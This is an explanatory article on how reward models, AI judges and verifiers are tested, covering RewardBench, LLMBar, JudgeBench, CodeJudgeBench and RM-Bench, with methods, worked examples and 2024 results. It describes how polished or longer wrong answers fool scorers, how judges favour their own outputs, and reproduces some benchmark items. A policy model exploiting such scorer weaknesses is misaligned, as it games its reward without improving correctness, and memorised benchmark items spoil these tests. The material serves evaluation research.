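# Benchmarks of hard, correctness-critical comparisons for reward models and AI judges

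## Reward models, AI judges and verifiers, and how they are tested

A language model can write many answers to one question, and its developers need to sort the good ones from the bad far faster than people can read, so they leave most of that work to other software. A reward model scores an answer's quality with a number. An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually in words. A verifier decides whether an answer is correct. The output of these systems can determine which answer a user sees. It is also used to train new models, so a system that favours a fluent wrong answer over a plain right one will train them to do the same. Researchers therefore test these systems on answers whose quality they already know.

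### What each one takes in and puts out

An arithmetic question from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* can illustrate reward models, AI judges and verifiers: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The answer is 77. Suppose response A adds the eight primes and gets 77, while response B counts 1 as a prime and gets 78.

A reward model takes a question and one response and outputs a single score, with no explanation. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a score instead of the next word. It might give response A a 2.0 and, in a separate run, response B a 1.0.

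An AI judge typically receives the question, both responses and some instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt instructing the judge to be impartial, ignore the length and order of the answers, briefly explain its comparison, and finish with a letter for A, B or a tie. Many later judges use prompts loosely based on this one. In the primes example, a good judge would write that B wrongly includes 1 and finish with A. Judges can also grade one response at a time, or be given a reference solution in the prompt.

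A verifier checks one response, often against a reference answer (the known correct answer, here 77), and outputs yes or no. For sums, it can be a few lines of code that extract the final answer and compare it with 77. Programming tasks can have many correct solutions, so the verifier runs the submitted program on cases with known results. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers has to return 55 for the tenth. When answers come in too many forms for simple code to check, the verifier may itself be a language model.

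The roles of reward models, AI judges and verifiers overlap. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, point out that a reward model can do a verifier's job and that a judge's preferences can serve as a training reward. They see these lines of work gradually merging.

### From two scores to a probability

A reward model's number has no unit, and a score of 2.0 means nothing until there is another score to hold it against. The usual way to compare them is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person would prefer the first is

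$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

With the scores above, $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ about 2.72, so the probability for response A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%.

To train a reward model, someone compares two responses and labels one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then adjusts the model to minimize the loss, $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 1.0, the loss is 0.31, and it rises to 1.31 if the scores are swapped.

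Nothing in the formula refers to correctness. If the people who labelled the data liked long answers, the scores will follow length. A developer can use the same formula to push the scores towards correctness by training on pairs in which the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. Human preferences also may not fit a single number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, notes that these preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and mix several qualities together.

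Most benchmarks use only the sign of the score difference, not the probability. A pair counts as a win if the chosen response gets the higher score, whether by 0.01 or by 10. Accuracy is the share of wins, and random guessing gives 50%.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a scorer is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them all, and the user gets the top one. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten, thirty tries will include at least one right answer about 96% of the time, but the user gets a right answer only if the scorer rates one highest.

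In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts. A reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version. The classic optimiser, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another network to predict the reward, reinforces outputs that beat the prediction, and clips each update so that one batch cannot move the policy very far. Flaws in the reward lead to flaws in the policy's responses. Lambert recounts, for example, that early RLHF systems drifted towards longer answers for marginal gains in preference.

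Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier. A correct answer earns a positive reward, typically 1, and a wrong one earns 0. The term comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 paper Lambert co-wrote on training open models, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully. A popular optimiser is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's extra network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same upward push as a right one.

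### Testing by agreement with people

AI judges were meant to stand in for human raters, so the obvious test was how often they agreed with them. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. They gathered about 30,000 more from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two anonymous replies. The MT-Bench results did a lot to gain acceptance for AI judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

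GPT-4's overall agreement with people is limited evidence about hard comparisons, because many of the pairs were easy to judge. The six models compared ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a raw model with no chat training. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% of the time on the most equal ones. As models improve, the equal pairs are the ones that matter. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials it accepted an incorrect answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when given the question alone.

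Human votes are also a noisy target. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *RewardBench* that disagreement between annotators caps accuracy on the older preference test sets at between 60% and 70%. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, cite agreement between annotators of 66% in a dataset called AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, and compare both with a chance level of 50%. That comparison is unfair to MT-Bench because the 63% includes ties, and with ties random voters would agree only 33% of the time. Without ties, agreement is the 81% above. The votes are still noisy, though. When Zheng and colleagues showed voters GPT-4's reasoning in cases where the two had disagreed, the voters were willing to change their choice 34% of the time.

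Noise in the labels for hard proofs and programs probably doesn't average out, because crowd workers lack the expertise and time to check the work and can judge only length, tone and layout. Tan and colleagues give an example from information theory. A channel adds noise of power 1 to a signal, the total output power may not exceed 2, and the question is how many bits the channel can carry. One response takes the signal power to be 2 and gets 0.79 bits. The other correctly applies the limit to signal and noise together, which leaves a signal power of 1, and gets 0.5 bits. Both are short, tidy derivations from the same textbook formula. A hundred people who don't know the subject would be judging presentation, and if they leaned the same way, the label would look reliable.

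Tan and colleagues conclude that a judge should first check whether a response follows the prompt, then whether it is correct, and use style only to decide between responses that pass both checks. It is impossible to tell from crowd votes which of these criteria a voter had in mind.

### Labels that do not depend on taste

Zeng and colleagues had already built a benchmark, LLMBar, around the first of those criteria, instruction following. It consists of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. Experts who judged a sample of 80 pairs agreed on 94% of them. The team made 100 of the pairs by cleaning up existing preference data and designed the other 319 to mislead judges into choosing the wrong response.

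To build the largest group of traps, the team matched an instruction with a similar but different one from the same dataset. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger writer answered the similar one. Each pair has a plain response that does the requested task and a polished one that does a different task. The team then dropped the candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand.

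The best GPT-4 judge, with an elaborate prompt, reached 82.8% on the adversarial comparisons, where the experts agreed 95% of the time. Two reward models from AlpacaFarm scored 31% and 38%. Some of the difficulty comes from the filter, which kept comparisons that ChatGPT got wrong. But random guessing would score about 50%, so these reward models were responding to something that favored the wrong answers. Surface polish is the most obvious candidate.

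### The first RewardBench

In March 2024 Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They tested more than 80 models, including chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. A DPO model's score for a response is based on how much more probable the response is under that model than under the model it started from. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored highest.

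| Part | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | ArmoRM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction (419 of the pairs are LLMBar's) | Looks good but misses the instruction | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one | Does the opposite | 92.2% |
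| Reasoning | 1,431 | Reference solution in mathematics, or working code | A model's wrong solution, or buggy code | 97.3% |

The Chat part was nearly solved when it was released, with 18 of the 20 top models that Lambert and colleagues list scoring above 90%. This is because of how its pairs were built. One group of 100 pairs compares responses from GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models available, with responses from Alpaca 7B, a small early model. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) criticises this method because when the better response comes from a stronger model, a scorer can succeed by recognising how strong models write.

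RewardBench's own results support the criticism. Starling-RM-34B, one of the leading reward models, scored 96.9% on Chat, where the stronger model's answer is normally the right one. It scored 31.3% on LLMBar's neighbouring-instruction pairs, where the stronger writer's answer is the wrong one. The filter against ChatGPT accounts for some of that gap, but a reward model that scored answers mainly on content seems unlikely to produce it.

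The 97% on Reasoning needs a different explanation, or perhaps two. The mathematics pairs set a human-written solution against a language model's failed attempt, so a reward model could again choose correctly by recognising which answer a human wrote. In the code pairs, the two programs often differ by only a token or two, so style can barely distinguish them. Tan and colleagues suspect that the test had leaked into training, since PRM800K, the dataset behind the mathematics pairs, had become common training material for reward models. They consider this likely but did not test it, and it does not obviously explain the code results. The best models may have become good at spotting small bugs in short functions. In either case, the benchmark was saturated on these parts, meaning that the best systems scored too high for it to separate them.

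Harder tests followed within about a year. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers from the same model, RM-Bench inserts small errors and varies the style, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly unpublished human prompts with four responses to choose from. Models that had looked nearly perfect on earlier tests did much worse on these. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, did barely better than chance on JudgeBench, although it could solve a good share of the underlying problems.

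Developers use these benchmarks to choose a scorer for training, and a high score is useful to them only if it goes with a better final policy. Lambert and colleagues had not yet shown this when they published RewardBench, and they named the link between benchmark scores and usefulness in RLHF as the crucial next step.

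## Pairs built from one model's own right and wrong answers: JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues released JudgeBench in October 2024. It consists of correctness-critical pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one objectively correct and one incorrect, with styles as similar as possible. A judge that relies on polish or length should do no better than chance.

The idea follows from Tan and colleagues' rule that instruction following matters most, then correctness, then style. They illustrate it with a question about the capital of Spain. The response "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question, so it loses to "Barcelona", which is wrong but is an attempt to answer. "Barcelona" would lose to "Madrid", even if that answer were curt. In a correctness-critical pair, both responses attempt the task and are similar in style, so the correct one is better.

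Putting instruction following first is debatable. A user who believes the wrong answer "Barcelona" is arguably worse off than one who gets an irrelevant sum and asks again. This matters little for JudgeBench, where both responses normally try to answer the question.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The ordering is harder to apply when a response reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, one response might count 1 as a prime, then make an addition error that happens to give the correct 77. Another might list the right eight primes but add them incorrectly and get 78. Tan and colleagues' second criterion covers both facts and logic, so it supports either choice. The first response is better for a user who only wants the number, but rewarding it in training reinforces a bad method.

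JudgeBench judges responses by their final answer, except in programming, where it runs the whole program against tests. This sometimes leaves no real difference between the two responses in a pair. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses a statistical model to find suspect test items, found a spatial puzzle in JudgeBench whose expected answer is 6. Both responses reach 6 through muddled reasoning.

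Grading the reasoning as well as the final answer would help, but it requires a grader. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses a calibrated AI judge to look for shortcuts behind the answers in a main set of 3,528 solutions from eleven models. A benchmark for judges would be partly circular if its labels came from another judge. Final answers are a crude target, but a program can usually check them.

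### From exam questions to pairs

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the hypothesis that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. Their pipeline selects questions that a model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

JudgeBench takes its questions from datasets with known answers, so its labels don't depend on taste. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. The logic puzzles and competition mathematics come from LiveBench, and the programming contest problems come from LiveCodeBench. LiveBench adds new questions every month, which lowers the risk that the answers were in a judge's training data.

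Next, a single strong model, GPT-4o, answers each question several times. For MMLU-Pro, Tan and colleagues drew 100 questions per discipline and collected five responses to each, for a total of 7,000. If the right and wrong answers in a pair came from different models, a weaker model's errors might be too easy to spot, and a judge could choose by writing style, as with RewardBench's Chat pairs. AI judges also tend to favour their own responses, and this bias would be hard to separate from other influences on their choices if several models had written the pairs.

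Using one model seems to even out superficial differences such as length. The correct responses in JudgeBench average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561. Using one model may also make the test harder. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) reports that, on a similar benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, judges had significantly more trouble with pairs from one model, which were similar in length and style, than with pairs from different models.

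Matched pairs also let researchers vary style on purpose. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrite both responses in a JudgeBench pair in a more polished style, or pad the wrong one with irrelevant text, to test whether the judge still chooses correctly. They rule out doing this with RewardBench and MT-Bench because, when two different models wrote the responses, people may have chosen between them partly on style, so a rewrite could make the original label wrong.

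In the third step, grading, a short program looks for the final letter, which the MMLU-Pro prompt asks the model to repeat five times. This fails when a correct answer is in the wrong format. For example, GPT-4o was asked which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right. It correctly chose option I, the left lateral pterygoid, but wrote "IIIIi", so the program found no answer. If that response had entered the benchmark as the incorrect one in a pair, a judge could have been scored as correct just for spotting the typo.

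Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, grade the MMLU-Pro and LiveBench responses too, and gave it the correct answers. They dropped every response on which the two checks disagreed. The checks agreed on 97.7% of the 7,000 MMLU-Pro responses, so this removed about 160. But *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a pair that stayed in despite a disagreement over a response that took an instruction to put the answer in bold too literally and ended with "bold 4".

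Finally, the pipeline keeps only questions with at least one correct and one incorrect response, and makes pairs from those. If GPT-4o answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that five independent tries include both kinds is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

For a question GPT-4o gets right half the time, this probability is 94%. It falls to 41% at $p = 0.9$ and 5% at $p = 0.99$, so questions that GPT-4o almost always gets right mostly drop out. Questions that are far too hard for it drop out less reliably, because a blind guess among ten options has $p = 0.1$, which also gives 41%. Some of the "correct" responses in the knowledge part are therefore probably lucky guesses.

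Of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 347 had both correct and incorrect responses. Tan and colleagues picked 11 pairs at random from each discipline, 154 in total. Another 98 pairs cover reasoning, 56 cover mathematics and 42 cover coding, so JudgeBench has 350 pairs in all.

### The Gaussian channel, worked through

The information theory question about the noisy channel shows how little two responses can differ. The channel adds noise $Z$ to a signal $X$, so the output is $Y = X + Z$. The noise has mean zero and power 1 and is independent of the signal, and the output power may not exceed 2. The task is to find the channel's capacity in bits per use.

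The standard formula, as Xie gives it in lecture notes on information theory, is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the limit on the signal's power and $N$ is the power of the noise. Here $N = 1$, and the work lies in finding $P$. Because signal and noise are independent and the noise averages zero, their powers add:

$$E[Y^2] = E[X^2] + E[Z^2]$$

The output limit of 2 therefore leaves 1 for the signal. With $P = 1$ the capacity is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits.

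The incorrect response's only mistake is setting $P = 2$, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 \approx 0.79$ bits. Its formula, noise power and arithmetic are correct, and it explains how it converts the logarithm to base 2.

*Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) also gives the capacity as half the base-2 logarithm of output power over noise power. Here that is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2/1)$, or 0.5 bits, with no need to work out the signal power. A judge can settle the pair in one line with this version. If it uses only the usual version and doesn't account for the problem's limit on the output, it will also get 0.79 bits and choose the wrong response.

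### The scores of 2024

JudgeBench reports consistent accuracy. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Two correct verdicts count as right, as do one correct verdict and one tie, but contradictory verdicts or two ties count as wrong. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the baseline for guessing. That isn't obviously the right baseline, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would get both orders right only a quarter of the time.

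These are some of the results, in per cent. They are history now: *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores as high as 93.5% for recent models.

| Scorer | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, writes its own answer first | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes its own answer first | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
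| Llama 3.1 405B, writes its own answer first | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes its own answer first | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |
| Skywork Critic 70B, fine-tuned judge | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| PandaLM 7B, fine-tuned judge | 9.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 13.1 |
| Skywork Reward 27B, reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

The plain prompt asks GPT-4o to name the better response without explanation. The other prompt, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, asks it to solve the problem first and then compare both responses with its own solution. With the second prompt, GPT-4o judged 20 more of the 350 pairs correctly. Its coding score fell, but only by one pair, which shows that small differences in coding scores mean little. Results on the full set are more stable. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge part from 154 pairs to 770, the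 scores of six models moved by up to about four points and their ranking stayed the same.

Most of the fine-tuned judges, smaller models trained specifically to compare responses, scored well below 50%, mostly because they failed to pick a winner consistently rather than because they preferred wrong answers. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments. One version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable verdict in 246, sometimes writing a score such as "10/10" instead of choosing. JudgeLM-7B gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of pairs when the order of the responses changed. PandaLM and JudgeLM also accept only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues often had to cut off the beginnings of the responses.

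Where Tan and colleagues also tested the base model, the fine-tuned version did better, so the low scores don't show that fine-tuning made judges worse, either. Skywork's 8B judge scored 53.4%, against 40.9% for its Llama base model. Mistral 7B, the base of the smallest Prometheus 2, scored about 7%. With the plain prompt, it picked the first response in 624 of 700 judgments.

The five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, and the best of them matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a specialised verifier trained from a weak model can judge a stronger one. They may be right, but the scoring rule favours reward models. Reward models score each response separately, so their verdicts can't change with the order of the responses, and one that scored at random would still get about 50%. Four of the five got exactly 50% on the coding pairs,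 which gives no evidence that they could tell working programs from broken ones.

### The penalty for judging one's own answers

JudgeBench uses questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, so the test may be unusually hard for GPT-4o. To measure this, Tan and colleagues ran the pipeline again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the responses, which produced 270 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 51 in reasoning, 34 in mathematics and 31 in coding.

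| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude's score dropped 19.5 points on pairs built from its own answers. GPT-4o scored higher than any other model on Claude's pairs, but slightly worse than it did on its own pairs. Tan and colleagues infer that Claude's pairs are harder in general, so Claude's drop comes partly from that extra difficulty and partly from judging its own answers.

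A rough calculation can separate the penalty a model takes when judging pairs built from its own answers from the extra difficulty of Claude's pairs. Claude led GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailed it by 9.1 on Claude's, a swing of 16.8 points. If Claude's pairs are harder for both models by the same amount, the swing is the sum of the two models' penalties. Splitting it evenly gives each model a penalty of about 8 points and leaves about 11 points for the extra difficulty. These are loose estimates because the even split is a guess and the samples are small.

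This estimate implies that GPT-4o would have scored in the mid-60s, about level with Claude, on equally hard pairs written by another model. The way the pairs were made therefore partly explains the much-quoted result that GPT-4o barely beat guessing on JudgeBench. It doesn't fully explain it, since Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no part in writing the pairs and did about as badly or worse.

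Tan and colleagues argue that the bias affects only the model that wrote the responses and that all other models are compared fairly. This seems a bit too strong. GPT-4o-mini, or any model trained on GPT-4o's output, could plausibly share some of GPT-4o's blind spots, and the experiment with Claude's pairs wasn't designed to test this.

### Later suites built the same way

The pipeline works with any dataset that has checkable answers and any model that is sometimes wrong, so researchers can make new pairs when the old ones get too easy. By July 2025, JudgeBench's coding pairs had become too easy. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on them and built a larger set from the errors of newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

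CodeJudgeBench has 5,352 pairs based on 1,055 contest problems. In 2,103 of them, the judge has to choose between two programs. In another 2,409, it gets a faulty program with its error message and has to choose between two repairs. Each of the other 840 pairs consists of two test cases, each an input with an expected output, and one of the expected outputs is wrong. The judge can't run any code. Jiang and colleagues average the results over both orders, so guessing scores 50%.

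Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59.1% accuracy over the three tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 54.8%. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad code, averaged 55.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before giving its verdict, had the highest average at 82.1%. For some judges, moving the correct response from first place to second changed accuracy by as much as 14%.

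These results also suggest a penalty for models judging their own answers, though a smaller one than on JudgeBench. Jiang and colleagues split the program pairs by the model that wrote them and tested twelve judges on each group. Given only the code, the judges averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three models were also among the judges, and each did worst on its own programs relative to the average judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was 6 points below average on its own programs, but 1 and 3 points below on the others.

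It is less clear that the comparison is fair among judges that wrote none of the answers. QwQ, an open model that wrote none of the programs, was much better at judging Claude's programs than Gemini's, while RM-R1-32B did comparatively well on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges respond to coding style or formatting as well as correctness. In line with this, the judges did slightly better with the full response than with the code alone (71% against 69%). The surrounding text may contain useful explanation, or it may just give the judges more style to respond to.

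*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the pipeline beyond JudgeBench's subjects. Its benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, has 1,483 pairs, again from GPT-4o, on questions ranging from competition mathematics to common sense. GPT-4o's consistent accuracy was 45% overall, 54% on mathematics and 32% on the "everyday" part, which covers inductive, causal and common-sense reasoning. GPT-4o's scores are again probably too low because it wrote the responses, but most other judges without long reasoning also did worse on everyday questions than on mathematics.

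Xu and colleagues also used this kind of sampling to make training data. They took 20 answers per question from open models, sorted them by final answer and formed about 10,000 pairs. Training a 7B judge on these pairs, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts in both answer orders, raised its JudgeBench score from 49.1% to 56.9%. Standard fine-tuning on a larger model's written judgments of the same pairs lowered the score to 42.9%.

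*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBench-Pro, which builds on JudgeBench but no longer matches the two responses in style. A language model rewrites the incorrect response to add features that judges are known to favour, while keeping the wrong answer as far as possible. On the resulting 1,178 pairs, four of five strong models did no better than guessing, and the average error rate was 25.9% higher than on JudgeBench. The underlying questions are much the same, so most of the extra errors presumably come from presentation.

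## Subtle planted errors and the pull of style: RM-Bench

JudgeBench's method needs questions with known answers, because a program has to sort right responses from wrong ones. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, but a benchmark builder can plant an error in a good response to create a wrong one. Liu and colleagues did this for the chat part of RM-Bench, which they released in October 2024. They also rewrote every response in three styles, to measure how much a reward model's choice depends on content and how much on presentation.

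### Where the errors come from

The chat part began with 519 factual prompts from AlpacaEval, an existing set of chat questions. GPT-4o answered each one and was then prompted to insert factual errors into its answer. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained an error. Prompts that failed either check were dropped, leaving 129 pairs.

For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues used errors that GPT-4o made naturally. As in JudgeBench, they sampled several responses to each problem and kept a correct one and an incorrect one, using known answers to check the mathematics and test cases to check the code. This gave 529 pairs in mathematics and 228 in code.

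The other 441 pairs concern safety. In 284 of them, the request is harmful, the chosen response refuses, and the rejected response, from an uncensored open model, complies. In the other 157, the request only sounds harmful, such as one asking how to kill an enemy in a video game. The chosen response helps, and the rejected one comes from GPT-4o instructed to be overcautious.

So only about a tenth of the 1,327 pairs contain a planted error, and the safety pairs aren't subtle at all, since one response helps and the other refuses. (Liu and colleagues also give a count of 183 chat pairs. The smaller number matches the total of about 1,330 in *AdaJudge* (2026), but the published chat percentages only work out with 183, so they probably come from a different version of the set.)

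### Three answers about Schrödinger's cat

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored it 4.48. The second answer wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" but is otherwise identical, and it scored 4.47. The third, which scored 4.66, repeats this error and adds that the experiment highlights "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics".

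The correct answer scores 0.01 higher than the second, which counts as a full win, but under the Bradley-Terry formula it is only a 50.2% preference, practically a coin flip. The extra clause in the third answer raises its score by 0.19 without adding any information about the cat, and the correct answer loses to it.

A physicist could defend the second answer in this example, because in the usual textbook treatment the cat does become entangled with the radioactive atom. Small planted errors carry this risk because the change has to be slight enough to miss and still make the answer definitely wrong.

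### Nine comparisons per prompt

GPT-4o's answers tend to be long and full of Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and bullet points. Liu and colleagues kept these answers as the most elaborate of three styles. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one. The correct chat answers average 423 tokens in the elaborate style, 351 in the detailed plain style and 40 in the concise style. The method assumes that restyling an answer doesn't change whether it is correct.

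With three versions of each response, there are nine ways to pair a chosen response with a rejected one:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy when the chosen response has style $i$ and the rejected one style $j$, with the styles numbered from 1 (concise) to 3 (Markdown). Then

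$$\text{easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}, \quad \text{normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}, \quad \text{hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

The more elaborate answer is correct in the easy comparisons and wrong in the hard ones. The overall score is the average of all nine cells. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that the official scoring gives the four domains equal weight, so the small chat domain counts as much as mathematics.

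A scorer that assigned random numbers would get 50% on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. A scorer that looked only at style and always preferred the more elaborate response would get about 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones, and 50% on the normal ones, where style gives it no basis for choosing. Both would average about 50% without assessing correctness, and only the breakdown by difficulty would distinguish them.

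In the normal comparisons for chat, the wrong answers are longer than the correct ones, averaging 406 tokens against 351 in the plain detailed style. A scorer that always chose the longer answer would do a little worse than chance there. In mathematics, the average lengths differ by no more than four tokens.

### The original scores

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These scores, in per cent, are from 2024, and the best models now do far better.

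| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (imaginary) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pure style (imaginary) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

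The Tülu model's results are close to those of the pure style scorer. It learned from votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, which fits the worry that crowds judge presentation when they can't check the content. But training on human preferences doesn't always produce this result. The same model scored 49.7% on the hard comparisons when trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences.

SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, has the opposite bias. It did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, so its high accuracy on hard comparisons partly reflects a preference for short answers. High hard accuracy is good evidence that a model is not swayed by style only if its easy accuracy is also high.

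Skywork's model had the best average. Its hard accuracy of 46.6% looks like guessing, but the breakdown by domain says otherwise:

| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 |

On the hard comparisons, the model was far below chance in three domains and nearly perfect in safety. These results average out close to 50%, although the model wasn't near chance in any domain.

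A result this far below chance shows that the model systematically favours wrong answers rather than just guessing, as with the reward models that scored below 40% on LLMBar. With 529 mathematics prompts, random guessing would rarely score more than about four points above or below 50%, even if the three hard comparisons for each prompt counted as only one. Reversing Skywork's verdicts on the hard mathematics comparisons would give 71.6% accuracy. Style is probably the cause, since it is what differs between the easy, normal and hard comparisons.

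Skywork's model could judge mathematics to some extent. With style matched, it chose the correct answer 65.9% of the time, which is odds of about 1.9 to 1. The odds rose to 7.1 to 1 when the correct answer was more elaborate and fell to 0.4 to 1 when the wrong one was. Roughly, then, correctness multiplied the odds by 2, while style changed them by a factor of 4 or 5. In code, correctness multiplied the odds by only 1.3, and style changed them by a factor of 2 to 3.

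Style biased some models in one domain but not in another. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 65%, 68% and 67% on easy, normal and hard mathematics, so style hardly affected it there. In chat it scored 92%, 73% and 24%, a bias that testing only on mathematics would not have revealed.

Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness separately from verbosity and other qualities, but this didn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues plotted the scores, the correctness scores clearly separated chosen from rejected responses only in safety. In mathematics and code, the two groups largely overlapped.

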